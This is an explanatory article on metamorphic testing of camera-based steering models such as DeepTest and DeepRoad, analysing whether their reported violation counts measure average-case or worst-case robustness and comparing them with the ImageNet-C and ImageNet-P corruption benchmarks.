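# Metamorphic testing of steering models: do its failure rates measure average-case or worst-case robustness?

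## Steering models, metamorphic tests and two meanings of robustness

A steering model is a neural network that takes images from a car's front camera and outputs a steering angle. Metamorphic testing is a way to find faults in software when nobody knows what the right output would be. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. For a steering model, the tester might add rain or fog to an image, brighten it or tilt it by a few degrees, and record a violation if the steering angle changes by more than a set tolerance. Such tests have found thousands of violations, usually reported as a count or as a violation rate, the number of violations divided by the number of tests.

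It is less clear whether such a failure rate measures how a model copes with ordinary disturbances or with the most harmful disturbance in some range. The two can differ greatly for the same model on the same images.

The design behind many of the tested models comes from NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) recorded about 72 hours of human driving and paired single video frames with the steering command the driver gave at that moment. They trained a network of about 250,000 parameters to reproduce the command from the frame alone. Training adjusted the parameters to reduce the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the network's commands and the target commands. The network received no labels for lane markings or road edges. On a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, the car steered itself about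 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. NVIDIA later called the design PilotNet in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), and testers still use it as a subject.

Human drivers mostly stay in their lane, so their recordings contain few examples of a car recovering from a bad position. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added artificially shifted and rotated views to the training data, and labelled each one with the steering command that would bring the car back to its proper place within two seconds. A network trained this way is supposed to change its steering angle when the view shifts sideways.

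### Testing without an answer key

A frame from a recorded drive comes with the human driver's steering angle, but a new image, such as the same road under snow, does not. The tester cannot realistically write down the correct behaviour in advance either, because a full specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver, as Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, observe. They add that an image has no single correct angle anyway, because a car can safely tolerate small variations.

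Software engineers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of deciding whether an output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a network of roads or cables. If the network is large, nobody can check that the path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from one point to another must equal the shortest distance back. The tester can run the program both ways, and if the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know the right distance.

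*Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives an even simpler example, the sine function. Suppose a program returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28°. Few people could tell whether that is correct. But the sine repeats every 360°, so the program must return the same value for 388°. This rule, written in radians as sin(x) = sin(x + 2π), is a metamorphic relation, which is a rule that fixes how the output may change when the input changes in a known way.

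Passing such a test proves little, since a program that returned zero for every angle would satisfy the rule. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) point out in *PSALM*, a study of how to select metamorphic tests, that one can add any whole number of turns to an angle, so a single starting value has infinitely many follow-up inputs. The tester therefore has to choose which ones to run.

The steering version changes the scenery in a road image instead of adding a full turn to an angle. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) start from the sine rule and then write its counterpart for driving: the model's steering angle for a road image with rain or snow added should equal its angle for the original image. Because a small change of angle may be harmless, they accept any difference up to an error bound. Tian and colleagues instead compare the new angle with the human driver's and allow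 an error of up to a multiple of the model's ordinary error.

Although it is written in the same notation as the sine rule, which is a theorem, the steering rule is a judgement about driving and can be wrong. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), a paper on metamorphic testing in general, separates violations caused by a fault in the program from violations that occur because the relation does not fit the case. Sideways shifts of a road image are an obvious candidate for the second kind, given how NVIDIA trained its network. Tian and colleagues concede that the correct steering angle is hard to define automatically after a rotation of 30 degrees.

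Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, checked how often people agree with metamorphic relations about what counts as a violation. They showed 15 licensed drivers a sample of 118 test pairs, from relations that covered speed as well as steering, and asked whether the model's predicted motion was reasonable. The drivers and the relations agreed in 66.2% of cases. In 14.8% the relation flagged a violation but the drivers saw nothing wrong, and in 19% the drivers objected to behaviour that the relation did not flag. These figures are rough, because agreement among the drivers was only fair, but they are still a reason not to assume that a model steered badly whenever it broke a relation's rule.

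### The failing share of one image

Suppose a tester has fixed a model, a tolerance and a list of allowed settings for one transformation. For an image x, the failing share p(x) is the fraction of those settings that cause a violation. For rotation, Tian and colleagues used ten settings, from 3° to 30° in steps of 3°. If the model satisfies the relation at every setting up to 24° but violates it at 27° and 30°, then p(x) = 0.2. If some settings carry more weight than others, p(x) is the total weight of the ones that fail.

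Versions of this quantity have several names. Zhou and colleagues define it for metamorphic testing in general, as the share of tests built from one source input that violate their metamorphic relation. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) uses the complement for image classifiers, the probability that a noisy copy of an image keeps its original label. The steering version replaces "keeps its label" with "stays within tolerance".

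Three failure rates for a whole set of images follow from p(x):

- The average-case failure rate is the mean of p(x) over all images. It is the chance that a random setting on a random image causes a violation.
- The worst-case failure rate is the share of images with p(x) above zero, meaning that at least one allowed setting breaks the relation.
- The worst-of-k failure rate is the mean of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. Here the tester draws k random settings for each image and counts the image as failed if any of them causes a violation. The chance that one draw does no harm is 1 − p(x), and the chance that all k do no harm is that number to the power k.

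With k = 1 the worst-of-k rate is just the average. As k grows it climbs towards the worst case.

In a hypothetical set of 100 images, 80 have no setting that causes a violation, so p(x) = 0, and the other 20 have p(x) = 0.2. The average-case rate is 20 × 0.2 / 100, or 4%. The worst-case rate is 20%. For worst-of-10, each of the 20 vulnerable images passes all ten draws with probability 0.8^10, about 0.107, and fails with probability 0.893, so the rate over all 100 images is 17.9%.

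All three figures can come from one round of testing. The results form a table with 100 rows for the images and ten columns for the settings, and each of the 1,000 cells is marked pass or fail. Forty cells are marked fail, which is 4% of the total. Twenty of the 100 rows, or 20%, contain at least one fail. If the tester draws ten cells at random from each row, with repeats allowed, an average of 17.9% of rows have a fail among the cells drawn. Whether a study measures average-case or worst-case robustness therefore depends on how the tester combines the cells, not on the tests themselves.

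The sheet has to survive, though. A published total of 40 violations in 1,000 tests fixes the average and leaves the worst case wide open, as different spreads of the same 40 violations show:

| How the 40 violations fall | Average case | Worst-of-10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 images fail at all ten settings | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 20 images fail at two settings each | 4% | 17.9% | 20% |
| 40 images fail at one setting each | 4% | 26.1% | 40% |

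A model that fails on four images under almost every transformation can have the same total number of failures as a model that fails on forty images under only a few transformations each. The two models probably need different repairs.

Zhou and colleagues use a similar-looking formula for a different purpose, to calculate the chance that a batch of n random tests finds at least one violation. For an overall violation rate r, this chance is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With r = 4% and n = 10 it is 33.5%, well above the 17.9% in the example, because each test may use a new image. As n grows, the chance approaches 100% for any model that has a single failing test. The formula measures how likely a search is to succeed and gives very little information about how robust the model is.

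### Four choices behind every rate

A failure rate is meaningful only after someone specifies the parameter range, the weights on the settings, the violation threshold, and how to aggregate over the settings.

The parameter range determines which disturbances count. Widening it can only add failing settings to an image, so the worst-case failure rate never falls. The average can rise or fall, depending on whether the new settings are harsher or milder. A list of ten rotations also leaves the angles in between untested, and a model that passes at 27° and 30° might fail at 28.5°. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that when an attack on a classifier finds no failing input, one may still exist. A worst-case rate from finitely many tests is therefore a lower bound on the rate for the full range. According to *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), getting closer to the true worst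 case typically requires specially designed attack algorithms, which often use the model's gradients (how the output responds to small changes in each part of the input).

The choice of weights can greatly change the average-case rate but has little effect on the worst-case rate. Weighting ten rotations equally treats a 30° camera tilt as no rarer than a 3° tilt. If each of the two failing settings in the example came up once in a thousand images in real driving, the failing share of a vulnerable image would drop from 0.2 to 0.002, and the average-case rate from 4% to 0.04%. The worst-case rate would stay at 20%, because it depends on which settings are on the list and not on how often they occur.

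Experiments by Liang and colleagues show how much the choice of changes can affect a violation rate. They used the same PilotNet network in both runs and tested it on recordings from Germany, with one follow-up test per recording. When they picked each change at random from nine hand-written relations, the violation rate was 13.09%. When a system of language models picked relations to suit each scene, from a more varied collection drawn from traffic rules, the rate was 19.08%. Each figure is a kind of average over a different mix of disturbances, and neither mix is based on data about how often those disturbances occur on German roads.

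The violation threshold affects all three rates. Zhang and colleagues ran Chauffeur, an open-source steering model from a competition held by the online school Udacity, on images with synthetic snow. They counted 4,839 violations with an error bound of 10° and 653 with a bound of 40°. Loosening the threshold never raises p(x), so none of the three rates can rise, though the gaps between them can widen or narrow.

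Average-case and worst-case robustness differ in whether they aggregate a model's errors by the mean or the maximum, and there are other options between the two. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) treat them as two ends of a spectrum and seek models that withstand most disturbances, but not necessarily all. Quantiles and q-norms, which are averages that give more weight to larger errors, also fall in between.

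### Attackers and weather

People usually choose between failure rates by asking who picks the setting. If only one of a hundred brightness levels sends the car the wrong way, an attacker who knows the model will use that level. The worst-case rate is then the share of images on which the attack succeeds. An attacker who has to guess blindly, with k tries, succeeds at the worst-of-k rate.

A model's failure rate in real rain is an average-case rate, because the rain isn't chosen to make the model fail. The rate depends on which kinds of rain cause failures and how often each kind falls. Tian and colleagues make much the same distinction between their work and research on attacks. In their account, attackers look for the least added noise that forces a mistake, while DeepTest is meant to find conditions that can occur in practice.

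This division may not hold once the car is moving. NVIDIA's system ran at 30 frames per second, so a minute of driving contains 1,800 images, many of them nearly identical. If spray, glare and shadow change from frame to frame, the same stretch of road gets many draws from the list of disturbances, and an image with p(x) = 0.2 has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten independent draws. Random disturbances would then cause some of the failures that an attacker would cause deliberately. But fog usually changes little from one second to the next, so the draws are far from independent, and one bad angle among thirty in a second may not move the car noticeably. Which effect is larger depends on how violations cluster during a drive, which tests on single recorded images don't measure.

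## DeepTest and DeepRoad: what their counts of steering errors measure

Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 erroneous steering angles when they ran DeepTest on three steering models. Zhang and colleagues counted thousands more with DeepRoad. The meaning of these totals depends on how each team made its images, where it set the limit for an error, and how it added up the results.

### How DeepTest makes its images

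Tian and colleagues took all three models from the Udacity competition, where Rambo came second, Chauffeur third and Epoch sixth. Epoch computes the steering angle from a single image. Chauffeur also uses features of the previous 100 images, and Rambo uses the differences between three consecutive images.

They changed the images in seven simple ways, with about ten settings for each.

| Transformation | Settings |
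|---|---|
| Rotation | 3° to 30°, in steps of 3° |
| Translation | 10 to 100 pixels along both axes at once |
| Brightness | 10 to 100 added to every pixel value |
| Contrast | pixel values multiplied by 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Scaling | enlargement by a factor of 1.5 to 6 |
| Shear | horizontal slant of −1.0 to −0.1 |
| Blur | four types of filter, most in several sizes |

Most of these lists run in only one direction. The images only get brighter and gain contrast, and they rotate and shift only one way. A model that fails only at dusk, or only when the camera tilts the other way, would pass every test. Tian and colleagues give no data on how often any of these settings occurs in real driving.

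DeepTest combined Adobe Photoshop filters to simulate rain and fog. It lists no severity levels for either, so each image apparently got one rainy version and one foggy version.

### A limit that depends on the model

A transformed image passes if

(human's angle − model's angle on the transformed image)² ≤ λ × MSE_orig

Here MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the unchanged images, and λ (lambda) is a factor that the tester chooses.

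The rule compares the model's steering angle with the human's, so an error that was there before the transformation can count as a violation. With λ = 1, some unchanged images would break the rule unless the model's errors all had the same size. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of unchanged images would break it at λ = 1 and about 2.5% at λ = 5. For any distribution of errors, the share stays below 1/λ, because otherwise these images alone would contribute more than the whole mean squared error.

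On average, most of the error seems to come from the transformation rather than being inherited from the original image. DeepTest reports a mean squared error of 0.41 for the transformed images that broke the rule and 0.035 for their originals.

The rule also gives a worse model a looser limit. Tian and colleagues scale the angles so that 1 stands for 25°, the largest steering angle in the data. They list clean errors of 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. They call these figures MSEs, but the figures are probably square roots of MSEs. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) say in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* that the competition scored its entries by root mean squared error (RMSE). Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) note in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* that Udacity reported an RMSE of 0.058 for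 Chauffeur. Tian and colleagues give Chauffeur's "reported MSE" as 0.06, which looks like the same number rounded. A true MSE of 0.06 would mean an RMSE of about 0.245. Du and colleagues trained a network that reached an RMSE of 0.19 on another part of the Udacity data and found it barely better than always steering straight ahead.

The difference matters a good deal once λ = 5 is turned into degrees:

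| Model | Listed clean error | Limit if the figure is an MSE | Limit if it is an RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 13.7° | 3.4° |
| Rambo | 0.05 | 12.5° | 2.8° |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 17.7° | 5.6° |

The right-hand column assumes that the test program squared the figures before multiplying them by λ. If the program used 0.06 without squaring it, Chauffeur's limit was 13.7°, whatever that figure represented. The published description doesn't settle which it did, so a reported error could mean a deviation of at least 3° or of at least 13°. On either reading, Epoch has the highest limit and Rambo the lowest.

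Software versions can also change the limit. Ul Haq and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.092 for Chauffeur on Udacity's test images, rather than 0.058, and attribute the difference to different versions of Python and its libraries. If the MSE were computed correctly, the higher RMSE would widen the limit for the same model by 59%.

### The filter on settings

A strong transformation might change the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues added a second threshold, ε, for the seven simple transformations. A setting such as "rotate by 12°" counts only if the model's MSE over all images at that setting is within ε of its MSE on the unchanged images.

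This filter removes the settings that do the most harm on average. If a model steered badly on nearly every image at 27°, its average error there would be so high that the filter would drop the setting, and none of those failures would be counted. The failures that remain are outliers, single images on which the model steers badly at a setting it otherwise handles well.

Together, the two thresholds also limit the violation rate at any one setting. If we take Chauffeur's listed error of 0.06 at face value, with λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, a setting passes the filter only if its mean squared error is at most 0.09, and an image violates the rule only if its squared error is above 0.30. If more than 30% of the images broke the rule, they alone would push the mean above 0.09, and the filter would exclude that setting from the results.

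Average error may rise because the transformed road calls for a different angle or because the model fails on the transformed images. The filter discards the setting in both cases, so the model's errors there aren't counted. Since the average error depends on the model, the filter can keep different settings for different models. Tian and colleagues list no rotation violations for Chauffeur or Rambo, which could mean that both models did well on rotated images or that the filter discarded the rotations at which they failed.

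DeepTest did not apply the filter to rain and fog, on the grounds that neither should change the steering angle. In a separate experiment, it reports an error of 0.18 for Epoch in fog, against 0.10 on clean images. That gap of 0.08 is larger than 0.05, the loosest ε it tried, so the filter would have excluded all of Epoch's fog results.

### 6,339 errors, but out of how many tests?

The count for simple transformations depends heavily on λ. The figures below are totals for all three models. The first column of counts uses ε = 0.03, and "guided search" refers to images with several transformations applied together.

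| λ | Simple transformations | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

(In their running text Tian and colleagues swap the totals for rain and fog at λ = 5. The breakdown by model confirms the figures given here.)

The filter matters less than λ but still matters. At λ = 5 the simple count rises from 95 to 641 as ε goes from 0.01 to 0.05. Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5 and ε = 0.03 for their headline figure, which breaks down as follows:

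| | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

Almost two thirds of the errors come from one model, Rambo, in one kind of synthetic fog. This may be partly because Rambo's input consists only of the differences between consecutive images, which shrink when fog lowers contrast. Without fog, Chauffeur has more errors than Rambo. Epoch has the fewest errors with or without fog, even though its clean error is the largest. Its low count is at least partly due to its looser limit.

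Turning these counts into rates requires the number of images, which DeepTest does not give for the error counts. It used 1,000 images to compare how transformations affect the network's neurons, but the error counts must cover more than that, because Rambo's 4,112 fog errors require at least 4,112 images if each image had one foggy version. Udacity's test set has 5,614 images, and DeepTest probably used all of them.

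On that assumption, Rambo failed on 73% of foggy images and 0.5% of rainy ones, while Chauffeur failed on 12% of rainy images. For the simple transformations, testing three models on 5,614 images with about 70 settings gives almost 1.2 million tests, and the 330 errors are 0.03% of them. The true rate is higher, because the filter removed an unknown number of settings. The total of 6,339 errors combines a condition in which one model failed on most images with hundreds of thousands of tests that produced almost no errors.

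### A search for unused neurons

The guided search selects images that increase neuron coverage, although it can look like a search for the worst case. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output, rescaled within their layer, exceeds a threshold (0.2 in DeepTest) for at least one test image. The search starts from an original image, applies two randomly chosen transformations at random settings, and keeps the result if coverage increases. Later rounds can transform the kept images again, and the search tries successful transformations first.

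DeepTest's search keeps settings that activate new neurons, regardless of how they affect the steering angle. A worst-case search would keep whichever setting moved the angle furthest from the correct one, but DeepTest's search would discard that setting if it activated no new neurons.

Tian and colleagues justify this by analogy with ordinary software testing, where testers try to run every line of code at least once. They also tested whether neuron coverage varies with a model's output, the steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three were statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a weak correlation can be. A correlation of −0.10 means that coverage accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranks. The correlations are also with steering angle rather than steering error, and a model that activates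 different neurons in left and right bends may steer correctly in both.

The guided images failed often. Starting from 100 original images, the search produced 254 for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. If the error counts refer to these images, the violation rates at λ = 5 were 35%, 29% and 77%. But every guided image combines at least two transformations, and no filter removed the harsh settings. Random pairs of transformations, chosen without a coverage signal, might have failed just as often, and Tian and colleagues report no such comparison for errors.

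Neuron coverage can also be nearly complete before the search begins. In one of Rambo's three sub-networks, the 100 original images already activated 97% of the neurons, so the search could add at most the remaining 3%.

Later research gives little reason to treat the error count from DeepTest's coverage-guided search as an approximation of the worst case. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) studied how realistic image transformations affected a driving network's neuron coverage and output. They describe the value of coverage as a hypothesis that researchers carried over from conventional testing. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared neuron coverage with the number of defects found and the naturalness of the test images, using data that included Udacity driving data. *Fuzzing the brain*, a paper on testing software for nerve stimulation, cites four other studies to support its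 judgement that such internal signals often fail to track anything meaningful about a model's outputs.

### DeepRoad's snow and rain

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and that its rain was a set of lines drawn over a dry scene. They argued that with images like these, one can't tell whether a wrong steering angle comes from a flaw in the model or from a bad test.

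DeepRoad uses a generative network instead. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos, and trained the network on these and sunny Udacity images. One part of the network compresses an image into a code meant to describe the scene independently of the weather, and another part turns the code back into an image with the other kind of weather. Training doesn't require paired images of the same road in sun and snow. Zhang and colleagues checked the results by eye and found them close to the real footage.

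DeepRoad compares the model's steering angle on the altered image with its angle on the original, so a model that always steers straight ahead would pass every test. This rule measures how much the weather changes the model's output, whereas DeepTest's rule measures how far the output is from the human's. A model that steers 12° wrong in sunshine but correctly in rain violates DeepRoad's rule at a bound of 10° but doesn't violate DeepTest's.

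| Model and weather | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

DeepRoad's fixed bounds in degrees make the models comparable, which DeepTest's limits do not. But the denominator is again uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues used two Udacity recordings, of 15,212 and 5,614 frames, and do not say which frames each count covers. The Autumn model's 11,635 violations in snow can't all come from the shorter recording. Its 5,279 violations in rain could, which would make its failure rate 94%, compared with 25% if the count covers both recordings.

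The row for Autumn in rain is odd for another reason. The angle moved by more than 40° on 5,279 images and by between 10° and 40° on none. The whole steering range in this data runs from −25° to +25°. This looks more like a complete breakdown of the model's output, or an error in converting units, than sensitivity to rain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it keeps no memory of earlier images. Its preprocessing may also contribute. Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between frames, and DeepRoad paints the weather onto each frame separately, so raindrops and snow texture may jump from one frame to the next.

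Zhang and colleagues propose that such counts can rank models by robustness, and they note that Rwightman was the most stable model although the other two had placed above it in the competition. The ranking of the three models holds at every bound in the table, but the size of the gap varies. At 10°, Chauffeur has 14 times as many violations as Rwightman in snow but only 8% more in rain.

### When the correct angle changes too

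All of these counts assume that the steering angle for the original image is still right for the new one. This is reasonable for rain, at least if the car keeps its speed, but doubtful for geometric changes.

Translation is the clearest case, since NVIDIA's engineers trained their network to steer back after a sideways shift. Du and colleagues also added an offset to the steering label whenever they shifted a training image sideways. DeepTest keeps the old label, so a model that correctly steers back can violate its rule. Translation accounts for 56 of the 330 violations from simple transformations. A tester could separate likely errors from corrections by checking whether the model steered away from the middle of the lane or towards it, but the published counts don't distinguish the two.

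Whether the original steering angle is still correct for a rotated image depends on what the image represents. If it represents the view from a camera that has slipped on its mount, the original angle is correct because the road hasn't moved. Du and colleagues kept the labels of rotated training images for a similar reason, that a model's steering should not depend on how its camera is positioned. If the rotated image represents a different view of a different road, the original angle may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues doubt that cameras on real cars capture such images often enough to matter.

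Tian and colleagues checked their 6,339 errors by hand and judged 130 of them (2%) to be false positives, meaning that the model's angle was safe. The rate was higher where the label is most doubtful, at 8% of simple violations (27 of 330) compared with less than 1% for fog. They call the check subjective and approximate. They were also judging their own tool, and they looked only at reported violations, so they could not have found dangerous angles that stayed within the limit.

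In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) wrote seven test rules based on traffic law and expert knowledge. They generated 3,846 new images from 942 originals and found 2,184, 1,314 and 941 abnormal predictions in three models, some of which predict speed instead of steering. If each model was tested on every new image, those are rates of 57%, 34% and 24%. They then showed results to 64 drivers, who considered most of the abnormal predictions genuine. Deng and colleagues criticize earlier work for reporting numbers of violations without checking whether they were real, which is slightly unfair to Tian and colleagues, who at least checked their own. But "most" is a much weaker claim than 98%, and the drivers in Liang and colleagues' study agreed with the metamorphic relations in only about two thirds of cases. The studies used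 different relations and judges, so the three figures aren't directly comparable, but they give some reason to think that 2% is too low.

### Average or worst case

Tian and colleagues ran each image at about ten settings per simple transformation, so they could have calculated a worst-case rate by counting the images that failed at least once. They published only total error counts.

Chauffeur's total of 97 brightness violations doesn't show how many images failed. With ten brightness levels, the 97 could come from as few as ten images that failed at nearly every level, or from 97 images that failed at one level each. If the test set had 5,614 images, between 0.2% and 1.7% of them failed at least once. The average failure rate over all levels is 0.17%, if the filter removed none of the ten. So the worst-case rate for these levels may be anywhere from almost equal to the average to ten times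 as high. Even the upper figure excludes any levels the filter removed and the brightness values between levels, which a search for each image's worst setting could reach.

Rain, fog and snow are different because each image has only one version for each type of weather. The model either fails on that version or doesn't, so the average-case and worst-case failure rates are equal. This rate covers only one style of synthetic weather. It doesn't measure how the model would do in heavier rain, or in the rain that would be hardest for it on a given stretch of road.

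DeepRoad could still have measured a worst case across weather types by counting the frames on which a model failed in at least one of them. At a bound of 10°, the Rwightman model had 334 violations in snow and 656 in rain. If both counts cover the same frames, it failed in snow, rain or both on between 656 and 990 frames.

Both teams therefore published the total number of threshold crossings over settings they had picked by hand. Dividing this total by the number of tests gives an average-case failure rate that weights every setting equally. DeepTest's filter removes the settings at which a model does worst, so the simple-transformation part of its count is further from the worst case.

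## Corruption benchmarks: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and their driving versions

DeepTest and DeepRoad each used their own list of transformations, and neither made clear how many tests produced its counts. Standard test sets for image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, avoid both problems. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two of them, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Both consist of altered copies of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 object classes.

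Hendrycks and Dietterich also wrote down the difference between average-case and worst-case robustness as two formulas:

- Corruption robustness is E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)]. Draw a corruption c at random, apply it to a random image x, and check whether the classifier f still gives the correct label y.
- Adversarial robustness is min_δ P(f(x + δ) = y), the accuracy under the most harmful change δ below some small size.

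Read literally, the second formula applies one change to all images. Attackers usually look for a separate change for each image, which matches the earlier definition of the worst case for steering models.

In the first formula, c is drawn from a distribution that should approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Hendrycks and Dietterich give no data on those frequencies. They picked corruptions they considered common and weighted each type equally.

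### How ImageNet-C scores a model

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four of weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four "digital" ones (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Where possible, the corruption also varies at random within a severity, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

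The score for one corruption is a ratio. Let E_s,c be the share of images that a model labels wrongly under corruption c at severity s. Then

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

AlexNet, an older network, serves as the baseline. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more than a change of brightness does. The division also means that one extra percentage point of error adds more to the mCE for a corruption on which AlexNet made few errors.

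A model can get a lower mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative mCE, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images.

| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption lowers its accuracy slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness, as distinct from overall accuracy, had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. DenseNet and ResNeXt were more robust, and the larger versions of both were the most robust.

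A fixed set of images can still involve hidden choices that affect results, such as the extra JPEG compression in the published ImageNet-C files. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested one network under the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise themselves and 10% on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference between the images.

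### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that change in small steps. In a translation sequence, for instance, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. It uses ten kinds of perturbation, including rotation, brightness, snow and motion blur.

The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's label changes. The flip rate is this probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations. When the picture was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18 changed its label at 15.6% of steps, or four to five times in a 30-step sequence.

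The flip probability is in effect a metamorphic violation rate with zero tolerance, and the flip rate compares the violation rates of two models. The test needs no correct label, only the rule that a tiny change should leave the output the same. As with DeepRoad, a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score.

ImageNet-P compares each frame with the one before it, except in the noise sequences. If a steering model's angle drifted by half a degree per frame for 30 frames, it would end up 15° off without ever exceeding a tolerance of 1° between neighbouring frames. DeepRoad's comparison with the original image would catch this drift at a bound of 10°.

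The flip probability, like a total of violations, doesn't determine the worst case. A value of 15.6% could come from 15.6% of the sequences flipping at every step while the others never do, or from every sequence flipping four or five times. The share of sequences with at least one flip could therefore be anywhere from 15.6% to 100%.

### How the design differs from DeepTest's

| | DeepTest | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
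|---|---|---|---|
| Range | seven simple transformations at about ten settings each, plus rain and fog | 15 corruptions at five severities | ten perturbations, each in 30 or more small steps |
| Weights | every error counts once | equal for severities; AlexNet's errors rescale each corruption | AlexNet's flips rescale each perturbation |
| Threshold | squared error above λ times the model's clean MSE | wrong label | label differs from that of the comparison frame |
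| Aggregation | total count | mean of 15 ratios | mean of ten ratios |

ImageNet-C divides every model's errors by AlexNet's errors, so its scores are comparable across models, unlike DeepTest's failure counts, which depend on limits specific to each model. ImageNet-C also keeps the harsh settings that DeepTest's filter would drop.

ImageNet-C can count errors without a tolerance, because a predicted label is either right or wrong. A steering version would need a tolerance in degrees, and its scores would depend on the tolerance chosen, as DeepRoad's counts did.

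Both benchmarks measure average-case robustness. A tester could also compute a worst-case rate over the 75 versions from the individual ImageNet-C results, but not from the mCE alone.

### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues argue that average-case and worst-case robustness are closely connected for noise added to pixels. They consider an image that a model labels correctly, and the share μ of copies it mislabels when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. They relate this share to the distance between the original image and the nearest image that the model gets wrong.

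Treat an image with n pixel values as a point in n-dimensional space, and assume that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary at distance d. Noise moves the point in all n directions, but only the movement straight towards the boundary can carry it across. That one component follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so it exceeds d with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Setting this equal to μ gives

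d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise is much longer, with a typical length of σ√n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this length is about 39. If a model fails on only 1% of random disturbances of this length, a well-aimed disturbance about 170 times shorter can make it fail.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on several classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. For one ImageNet photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A handwritten-digit network trained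 against attacks was an exception, because it resisted small attacks better but did not handle noise any better.

They also cite a theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a model errs on a share μ of noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem bounds the distance from the noisy images rather than from the clean original, but it holds for any model, including a steering model if "error" means an angle outside the tolerance.

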